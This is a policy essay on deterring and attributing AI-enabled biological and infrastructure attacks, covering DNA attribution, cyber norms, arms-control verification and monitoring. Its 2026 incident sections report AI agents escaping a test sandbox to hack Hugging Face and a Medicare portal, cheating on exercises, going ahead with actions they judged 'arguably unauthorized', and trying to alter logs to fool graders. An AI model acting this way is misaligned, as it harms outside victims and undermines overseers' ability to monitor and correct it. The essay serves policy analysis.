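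The main obstacle was access. WHO (2025) had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. China had shared none of this by the time of the report, and WHO could only ask again. China's refusal does not show that a laboratory was responsible, since governments also conceal embarrassing facts about markets and slow responses. But a government that had released a pathogen could refuse in the same way, and investigators would have trouble distinguishing the two cases.

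Cooperation does not always produce an answer either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists the anthrax letters, COVID-19 and Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak as cases in which investigators struggled to determine the origin. In the foot-and-mouth outbreak, they traced the virus to a site that a government-funded institute shared with a vaccine company, but could not prove which of the two had let it escape.

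### Reading the designer from the DNA

Engineered DNA may contain evidence of who designed it. Many sequences would do the same job, and an engineer's habits in choosing among them form a kind of signature. Software can learn to recognise these signatures from designs whose makers are known.

In 2020 a public competition tested this idea on plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Teams trained their models on labelled plasmids from a public collection of 81,833 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories, then had to identify the laboratories behind others (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge*). The winning model's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its first ten guesses 94.9% of the time. Combining the four prizewinning models raised these figures to 83.1% and 95.1%.

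Camargo and Soares (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, used another method, which placed the correct laboratory among its top ten guesses for 90% of plasmids. With only a tenth of the sequences, it still did so for 76%, so it may be of some use for identifying plasmids from laboratories that have published little.

Such models may be more useful for clearing suspects than for convicting them. The combined model's list had to include 177 of the 1,314 names to have a 99% chance of containing the right one. Investigators could then give the other 1,137 a lower priority, which would save a great deal of work, provided the culprit was among the 1,314.

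The main weakness is that a model can identify a laboratory only if its training data include that laboratory's work. The organisers put every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids in the collection into a single category, "Unknown Engineered", which covered almost two-thirds of the laboratories. A secret weapons programme or a person working alone will not have contributed to a public collection, so the software may instead name the known laboratory whose designs are most similar. An attacker could encourage this mistake by copying another laboratory's design habits.

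The probabilities the models attach to their guesses are also unreliable. For three of the four prizewinners, the stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A court, or a government considering retaliation, needs a better estimate. Crook and colleagues stress that the competition was very different from a real case, in which the DNA might belong to a whole organism and nobody would know the right answer.

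AI may complicate the method further. If a design tool makes most of the choices, the signature may identify the tool, which thousands of people can use. Investigators might learn which model generated a sequence without learning who asked for it.

American officials know that attribution needs to improve. In 2023 Asha George, executive director of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, told Congress in *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics* that the country lacked a plan and apparatus for finding out how biological events began. In July 2026 the commission (2026) called for investment in AI that could help trace pathogens. Its latest assessment is that the United States is still not fully ready to identify those responsible for the next attack.

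### What a developer's records could add

Even if investigators trace a pathogen to one person, they will not have shown that he used AI. He might have designed the pathogen himself, copied a published experiment or had help from a colleague. Without proof that he used AI, prosecutors could still convict him of the attack but not of breaking a ban on AI use, and developers would not know which safeguards had failed.

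According to Playtech, the suspects in an alleged bioterrorism plot in India in 2025 had reportedly used AI tools and online searches to learn about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. The police had suspects to question in that case, but after an epidemic they might have only the pathogen's genome to work from.

A company that runs a model on its own servers may have better evidence, such as the requests themselves, their dates and the account that paid for them. If the requests came before the outbreak and matched notes on a suspect's computer, they would be strong evidence that he had used the model, but they would not prove that he had made or released anything. The company would also have to keep the records long enough for investigators to use them, and the anthrax inquiry lasted more than eight years. If the suspect had run an open-weight model at home, there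 would be no company records.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 suggests what records can reveal before an attack. The company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In all five cases it described, the users had hidden their countries. Anthropic noticed these requests before there was a victim, which no outsider could have done. But no law required the company to act, as the physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026).

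The records did not establish what the scientists intended. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and whether their country had such a programme. In *Anthropic Park 2*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that people who conceal their identity prevent these checks, and that honest researchers have no reason to conceal theirs. His suspicion is understandable, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in every country, and a scientist in an excluded one would have to hide his location to use it even for harmless work.

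The cases also did not show that AI had been essential. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have achieved everything in Anthropic's examples without AI, although he thought it would make the techniques available to more people. Records can therefore show that someone asked for help, but not how much it helped.

### Which premises of deterrence fail

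*Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats* (Bidwell and Bhatt) describes deterrence through attribution, the threat that an attacker will be identified, as the US government's primary policy tool against biological weapons. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a more recent Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), also treats attribution as a deterrent but places it alongside prevention, detection and preparations for an outbreak.

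Everyone would notice a pandemic, but they might not recognize it as a breach of a ban. Deterrence by punishment also requires that the attacker be identified, that the threatened punishment be carried out, that the penalty be large enough, and that the attacker weigh the risks. These conditions fail in different ways for different attackers.

A state has enough to lose for punishment to deter it, but other governments may fail to identify it or to punish it. Suppose that investigators have a one-in-ten chance of convincing other governments that a particular state released the pathogen, and that those governments then punish it half the time. The chance of punishment is 5%, so the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain to deter the state. These figures are invented, but a state that controls access to its laboratories and patients can keep the chance of identification low. The disease itself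 may be a stronger deterrent, because it could spread back across the state's borders and kill its own people. Vaccinating them beforehand would reduce that danger but might also reveal the plan.

**A group** is easier to identify in some respects, because any member can talk, make a mistake or change sides, and because the group has to claim responsibility if it wants concessions. But a failed attempt may pass unnoticed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but made no one ill, and the authorities learned of the attempt only after the sect's nerve gas attack on the underground in 1995. A group that wants to survive and govern has reasons to avoid a weapon that would kill its own supporters. For a group that welcomes mass death, no penalty can outweigh the gain, even if everyone knows who is responsible.

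**An individual** is the hardest to identify, since he need not confide in anyone. Even if the police find him, no punishment can match the harm, and he may escape it by suicide. The threat of punishment would still deter some people. A trained scientist with a career and a family has much to lose, and at present he is relatively easy to find because investigators can start with a list of people who have the necessary skills and access. The FBI narrowed its search for the anthrax attacker in this way. If AI enabled many more people to do such work, there would be more potential attackers, and each would have less reason to expect to be caught because the list of suspects would be longer.

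## An attack on infrastructure carried out with AI

After a cyberattack on a power grid, engineers can usually restore the supply long before investigators name the attacker. A ban on use alone therefore has a better chance of working against attacks on infrastructure than against pandemics. Governments already have a rule of this kind. In 2015 a group of United Nations experts agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, which provides essential services such as electricity, water and health care.

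### The 2015 norm

Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* sets out the rule that a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" computer activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. It is one of 11 rules that the UN GGE (2015), a Group of Governmental Experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, recommended for peacetime. Each state decides which of its systems count as critical. A later UN report in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of cyber policy documents, suggests energy, water, transport, sanitation, finance and medical facilities.

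Like the Geneva Protocol, the norm does not ban developing or having the means of attack. The same experts acknowledged that states were developing such capabilities for military purposes, according to CCDCOE's *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams*, an analysis from a cyber defence centre in Estonia that works with NATO. But the norm is weaker than the Protocol. The UN OEWG's *Zero draft* (2021), from a later working group, calls all 11 norms "voluntary, non-binding". The norm also covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government can claim that its operation was lawful, and no inspectorate or court exists to check that claim.

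The experts said little about how to prove a breach. The UN GGE report notes that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory or networks may not be enough to blame that state. Governments disagree about what would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The 2015 GGE Report* that China regularly calls accusations without proof "irresponsible and unscientific". It also suggests that the United States may have to offer more concrete evidence than it used to. But such evidence may reveal how an intelligence service watches its rivals.

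### Intruders who only wait

Attackers usually have to enter a network and study it long before they can switch anything off. An intruder who reads files and keeps a way back in has not damaged the system or impaired its service, so he has probably not breached the norm. He may be spying, on which international law has no clear general ban, or he may be preparing to cut off the power in a future war. Both require much the same access, so the victim has to guess his purpose.

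In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Because some of the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these systems in a crisis. China denied involvement. If the agencies were right, China had prepared an attack in peacetime without clearly breaking the rule against carrying one out.

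These preparations leave traces on the victim's computers, whereas an army keeps gas shells in its own depots, where an inspector needs permission to look. A power company can search its own network without anyone's consent and remove whatever it finds, so it has a chance to stop the attack beforehand. The norm, however, gives victims no procedure for dealing with the state that planted the weapon.

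### Hours without power, years without an official culprit

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly asked all states to be guided by the experts' report. That same afternoon, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff drove to the substations and restored power to every customer by hand within about six hours. But the attackers had also disabled equipment for controlling substations remotely, and the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

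A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour.

NotPetya, in June 2017, did much more economic damage. The attackers hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data by paying. The Danish shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. The American drug company Merck lost production of some medicines and had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a government stockpile. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

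Ukraine accused Russia within days of both the 2015 power cut and NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility, and other governments took far longer to accuse it. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018. By February 2020 Britain had also blamed Russian military intelligence for the two power cuts, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over all three attacks.

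| Attack | Main service restored | Longer damage | Time until Britain publicly blamed Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2015 | 1 to 6 hours | Remote control impaired for more than two months | About four years |
| Power cut, December 2016 | About an hour | Little | About three years |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Days to weeks at most companies | Months of lost production at some | Almost eight months |

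The dates of public accusations exaggerate how long attribution took, since a government may know the culprit years before it says so publicly. Security companies had linked the 2015 attack to a known group of Russian hackers within weeks. Ukraine could repair the grid without waiting for an attribution, and the governments and courts that eventually responded were all still functioning. The response had little visible effect on Russia. None of the six officers has stood trial, and the same unit attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2022, during the full-scale invasion. The peacetime norm no longer applied to that attack, and a criminal charge added very little to what Russia already faced.

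### When a power or water failure cannot be undone

The Ukrainian power cuts were short because the attackers opened switches without destroying much heavy equipment. More lasting damage is possible. In 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only commands to its electrical controls. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers near Kyiv had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable safety devices so that engineers might damage equipment when they restored the power.

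Large transformers would be particularly hard to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, and utilities have recently waited two years or more for new ones. An attack that destroyed a few would be expensive, but operators could probably route power around them. If an attack destroyed many at once, there might not be enough spares, and parts of a country could lack reliable power for months.

A long power cut also disrupts other services. Waterworks need electricity for their pumps, many power stations need water for cooling, and repair crews need telephones and fuel. Most backup generators have only enough fuel for hours or days. A power cut is most dangerous after that fuel runs out, because each failure then makes the others harder to repair.

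The winter storm in Texas in February 2021 gives some idea of the harm an attack on infrastructure could do. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, and millions of people had to boil their tap water. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid's operator said the grid had come within five minutes of a total collapse, which might have taken weeks or months to repair. Texas restored its power and water and could compensate people for burst pipes, but the deaths were irreversible. An attack would do irreversible harm to a whole society if it killed far more people, or if the failure lasted so long that the institutions organising repairs also broke down.

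### What AI models could do in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checks whether they can carry out whole attacks by themselves on simulated computer networks. One of these attacks, on a simulated company network, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

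Both are closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI based this estimate on GLM-5.2, from June 2026, the best open-weight model it had tested by then. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer simulations, it matched a model almost seven months older and typically stalled around the eleventh of the 32 steps.

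Neither cost nor the models' safeguards were much of an obstacle. A full attempt at the simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it resembled. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI simply asked again.

If the lag held, open-weight models would have matched the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because the April models showed some of the largest advances it had ever measured. Its next result supports that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained far behind the leading American models.

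The simulations also do not show that a model could black out a city. They have no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The 32-step network simulates an ordinary company's, whereas power companies also have specialised control equipment. But the attackers of 2015 got into the Ukrainian power companies through ordinary office computers before they reached the controls. The test results are most relevant to that early stage, and they suggest that more people could soon complete it, including people who could not have without AI.

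### Hugging Face, July 2026

Two incidents in 2026 provide evidence about who notices when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers. They are less informative about harm, because neither victim was a power company and neither suffered lasting damage.

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into its servers and took passwords, other credentials and some private data. The company detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used, or even whether that model was open-weight or ran on a developer's servers.

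The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this yet. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected to a test of its models' hacking skills. At first, nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

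Attribution therefore took a week from the end of the attack, compared with almost eight months for the British and American accusations over NotPetya. The difference overstates the investigators' skill, because the party responsible had no wish to hide. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the victim, and it told the public the next day, whereas a hostile government would have kept quiet.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand why those messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Two outside research organisations, METR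 and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The second intrusion happened earlier but stayed hidden much longer. On 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

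Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed nothing. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It reported the incident on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, show what followed:

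- 11 September: staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it had arrived.
- 15 September: they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: the minister responsible informed the Prime Minister's office.

The government heard of the break-in 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI did not discover it for about eight weeks, then knew about it for four more without telling the victim. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He apologised for the delay and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

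The victim also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. According to the tabled documents, Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. That may have been sensible while the weakness was under investigation. But when only the intruder and the victim know about a breach and both prefer not to disclose it, other governments may never learn that there was anything to punish.

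### What the developer's records added

Hugging Face already knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI's alert and stored files helped to identify the culprit. In the Australian case, OpenAI's records revealed the breach itself. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, Information Age reports. The victims did not have this data, and few of them could have searched so much of it.

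The records also included the agents' written reasoning about their next steps. One agent attacking Hugging Face described its action as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. Such reasoning can show investigators that an agent was trying to cheat on a test rather than sabotage a company, which would be hard to learn from the damage alone. But OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to deceive automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors use, but a more capable model might succeed.

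If someone had run the same agents on an open-weight model, no developer would have received an alert or had past runs to search. Hugging Face would still have detected the attack and had its own logs, which might have led investigators to rented servers and then to a customer's payment details. But an attacker can rent servers under a false name or use computers he has already broken into. The Medicare intrusion would probably have gone unnoticed, since its discovery depended on the operator looking for it and then admitting it.

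Open-weight models also helped the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials on its own systems. Restricting open-weight models would take a useful tool away from investigators as well as attackers.

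### When nobody ordered the attack

The usual rules about use assume that a person decides to do something forbidden. OpenAI has described the July events as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its staff had put the agents in a closed environment and asked them to solve hacking exercises, some of which may have been impossible. The agents broke out to look for the answers. Most of the agents involved had already found the correct answer by cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores.

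The 2015 norm would not cover either incident. It applies to states that act intentionally or knowingly support someone else's attack, and the American government had neither ordered the break-ins nor known about them. The norm might apply if a military agency had been running the agents. Under international law a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders, and a court might extend this principle to software they operate. No court has yet done so, which means a government accused of attacking a power grid could claim that its agent had acted on its own.

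National criminal law has a similar gap. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Both are hard to prove if nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in until August. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent got the data without breaking any current law. No court has tested that conclusion. The federal police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

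On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for AI companies. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if its employee or agent pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not prove that any manager knew. A similar law for AI would bind the company that runs an AI agent, whether or not anyone ordered the agent to commit the violation. The law would still apply only after a violation, but the court would examine the company's earlier decisions, such as how well it had confined the agent.

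Such a penalty could influence a company like OpenAI, which has money and a reputation to lose. The agents have neither, and retraining repairs them rather than punishing them. Before 2026, a developer might have argued that no penalty could have made it more careful, because nobody expected its agents to attack outsiders. That argument is much weaker after two such incidents and so many notifications.

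The main objection is that punishment may discourage companies from looking for violations or reporting them. Suppose a company finds a break-in that outsiders have a one-in-twenty chance of discovering. If it considers only the penalties, it will report the break-in only if the penalty for concealment is more than 20 times the penalty it would face after reporting. The Australian government expects to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, which reduces the problem. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that a company can currently decide for itself whether to notify a victim. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to notify victims.

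A failure-to-prevent offence would have less effect on someone running an open-weight agent at home, who may know little about how to confine it and have too little money to pay for the damage. Someone who wanted an attack could give his agent a vague instruction, delete the logs and blame the software. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, wants to rule out the defence that someone "did not know the computer was loaded". Holding every operator responsible would achieve that, but it would also expose people who had taken reasonable care to liability, including security researchers who test agents to make them safer. A defence of reasonable precautions would protect those people. To use it, they would need to have kept their logs, which would be the best evidence of what they had asked the agent to do.

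## Checks that come before the harm

An attacker who already has a capable AI model may still have to question it, rent computers or order materials before anyone is hurt, and someone might notice him at each step. In 1932 the League of Nations' specialists on chemical warfare looked for similar chances to detect preparations for a gas attack, and found almost none that they thought worth using.

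### Why the League's specialists gave up on factories

The League of Nations committee concluded that, apart from its moral value, a ban on preparing chemical warfare was "not of much practical effect", mainly because a peacetime chemical industry could quickly turn to war. Governments could forbid the few substances, such as mustard gas, that had no known peaceful use, but any country with a chemical industry could soon make mustard gas from materials already on sale. Most other war gases were industrial products. If a treaty forbade only the army to hold them, the army could requisition factories' stocks whenever it wanted to attack. A list of forbidden substances would also go out of date as chemists discovered new poisons or found peaceful uses for old ones.

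Inspectors could not look for special equipment either, because gas warfare hardly needed any. In the First World War, armies fired most of their gas in ordinary types of shell. Sky-writing aircraft and the sprayers that farmers used on diseased trees could also spread it. Soldiers would learn most of what they needed for gas warfare in their normal training.

The third obstacle was commercial secrecy. Some governments already supervised a few taxed chemicals, such as alcohol and acetic acid, and the committee thought this worked well. But to cover everything that could become a war gas, they would have to supervise almost the whole industry, which would expose manufacturing secrets. Foreign inspectors would cause even more trouble, and a government could still evade them by storing half-finished products or disguising extra production capacity as spare parts.

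Even perfect supervision would only delay the use of gas, since factories could convert to making it once a war began. The committee admitted that the delay would give "a relative degree of security", because an attacker would start the war with little gas. The committee may have undervalued the delay, as a few weeks could be enough to hand out masks.

The committee made modest suggestions. Governments could require a permit to make mustard gas, so that no state could deny responsibility for a private factory, and could prosecute chemists who prepared forbidden weapons. Some members also wanted a compulsory professional society that would expel such chemists, but others disagreed.

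### How the Chemical Weapons Convention answered them

Under the general purpose criterion of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a banned weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes that this applies whether or not the convention lists the chemical, so the rule also covers newly invented poisons.

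The criterion's second part requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that this protects against abuse of the part about intent. An institute that studies protective clothing can justify a small amount of mustard gas but not fifty tonnes. The convention limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

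The League's committee saw no way to prove a government's intentions from its stocks. The convention avoids much of this difficulty because a government breaks the rules if it holds more than its stated purpose can explain, so nobody has to prove what it intends.

Inspectors cannot check every poison, so the convention lists certain chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and inks, which the League's committee had mentioned. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene. Members declare their activities with listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites. Watching a short list resembles the tax supervision that the committee had thought workable.

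These routine inspections are cooperative. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* says the inspectors check whether a declaration is complete and accurate and "do not adopt an investigative approach". By June 2014 they had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. Chemical companies had taken part in the negotiations, and governments had tested inspections at real factories beforehand, which helped settle the argument about trade secrets.

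A member that suspects another of violations beyond what it has declared can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory. The accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But the host may cover sensitive equipment, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

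The convention also took up the committee's idea of punishing individuals, requiring every member to make it a crime for people and companies to develop, hold or use chemical weapons. The proposal for a compulsory society has only a weak successor, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists can use when writing their own professional codes.

### What the inspectors missed

OPCW members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by 2023 the organisation had verified the destruction of all of it. A ban on use alone could not have achieved this. But the inspectors depended heavily on what governments chose to declare. Syria concealed part of its programme when it joined in 2013, and its forces later used chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's schedules of chemicals.

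In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Six months earlier the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile. The general purpose criterion already made a Novichok weapon illegal, but the schedules did not yet include these agents, so routine inspectors had no declarations about them to check. Members added the agents to the schedules in 2019.

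Challenge inspections were supposed to cover such gaps, but in the convention's first 24 years no government requested one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never asked for an inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection would have been safer and easier to defend legally, though Syria would have had several days to clear the buildings.

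The OPCW's staff first formally accused a member of using chemical weapons in their finding against Syria over the attacks of March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The finding came from an investigation after the attacks, not from a factory inspection.

### The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The League's committee thought it impossible to prevent preparations for germ warfare, because hospitals and bacteriological laboratories kept dangerous bacteria for ordinary medical work and nobody could supervise them all. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession anyway, but without formal verification. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk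 and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Negotiations on a protocol with inspections began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats, much as the League's committee had argued about chemical factories. The objection is stronger for biology because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors can infer little about an owner's purpose from the quantity in a freezer.

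In 2022 the members set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification. It works by consensus, so any delegation can block agreement. Its two-week session in August 2025 ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of a draft report. But the nearly finished passages on verification only set out what future discussions might cover. Governments can also still withdraw their consent to any part if the whole report fails.

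CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia objected to parts of the text in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Export controls on biological materials and equipment were also in dispute. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) expresses doubt that the delegates had made enough progress to finish on time. The delegates scheduled their last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement.

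Some delegates have privately begun to discuss other forums. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for many years, calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because investigations of alleged use would fall within its scope. If the talks in Geneva fail, governments could go back from checking possession to investigating use. Guthrie also points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. He may be right, but the Soviet programme suggests the ban worked mainly on governments that had little wish to break it.

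### Which of these methods suit AI

A general purpose criterion for AI would forbid anyone to hold a model in order to cause mass harm. Inspectors could not rely on quantity, which makes the chemical rule practical, because one copy of a model is as useful to an attacker as a thousand. A hospital and a terrorist may also need exactly the same model. An inspector might still learn something from the type of model. If someone has retrained a general model on data about toxins and removed its safeguards, an inspector has reason to ask why, though a researcher testing safeguards would take the same steps.

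Declarations and routine inspections require countable objects, which for AI are mainly computer chips and laboratory materials. Governments and companies could make four kinds of check before an attack.

| Check | What it observes | When | Does it cover an open-weight model run at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Requests and answers | While someone uses the model | No |
| Customer identification | Who pays for a model or a server | Before use | No, but it can cover one on a rented server |
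| Audit of data centres | Chips and the work they do | During training or large-scale use | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | Genetic sequences and their buyers | Between design and production | Yes |

### Monitoring what users ask

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read a request before answering it, and can refuse it. Usually a smaller program, a classifier, scores each exchange and blocks or flags the suspicious ones, and staff look at some of the flagged conversations. Of the four checks, only this one shows what someone is trying to do.

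The main weakness of screening AI requests with a classifier is that most of the requests it flags will be harmless, because dangerous ones are very rare. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags one harmless request in a thousand. Among 100 million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 100,000. Staff would have to read more than a thousand flagged conversations to find each real case. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce that work but miss more attackers, while lowering it would block more biologists and security staff. A careful attacker can also split questions among several companies, so that each sees only part of the plan.

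Records are useful only if somebody searches them. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover from its own data that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.

The loss of privacy is serious, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Others may also obtain the records, as when an American judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it over copyright. Companies can limit the damage by keeping only flagged conversations for long periods. Anthropic's 2025 rules, for example, allowed it to keep them for up to two years, which would have been too short for an inquiry as long as the one into the anthrax letters.

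### Identifying customers

Banks have to know who their customers are, and AI companies could do the same. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. A rule for cloud companies would also cover people who rent a server to run an open-weight model, which matters because the largest of these models need expensive machines.

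A company that checks customers' identities learns who is asking but not why. These checks may be useful mainly because they discourage people who would otherwise rely on anonymity and give investigators a name later. Attackers can use stolen documents or a front company, and the scientists whose accounts Anthropic blocked in 2026 had hidden their countries. Identity checks also don't stop a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any identity check.

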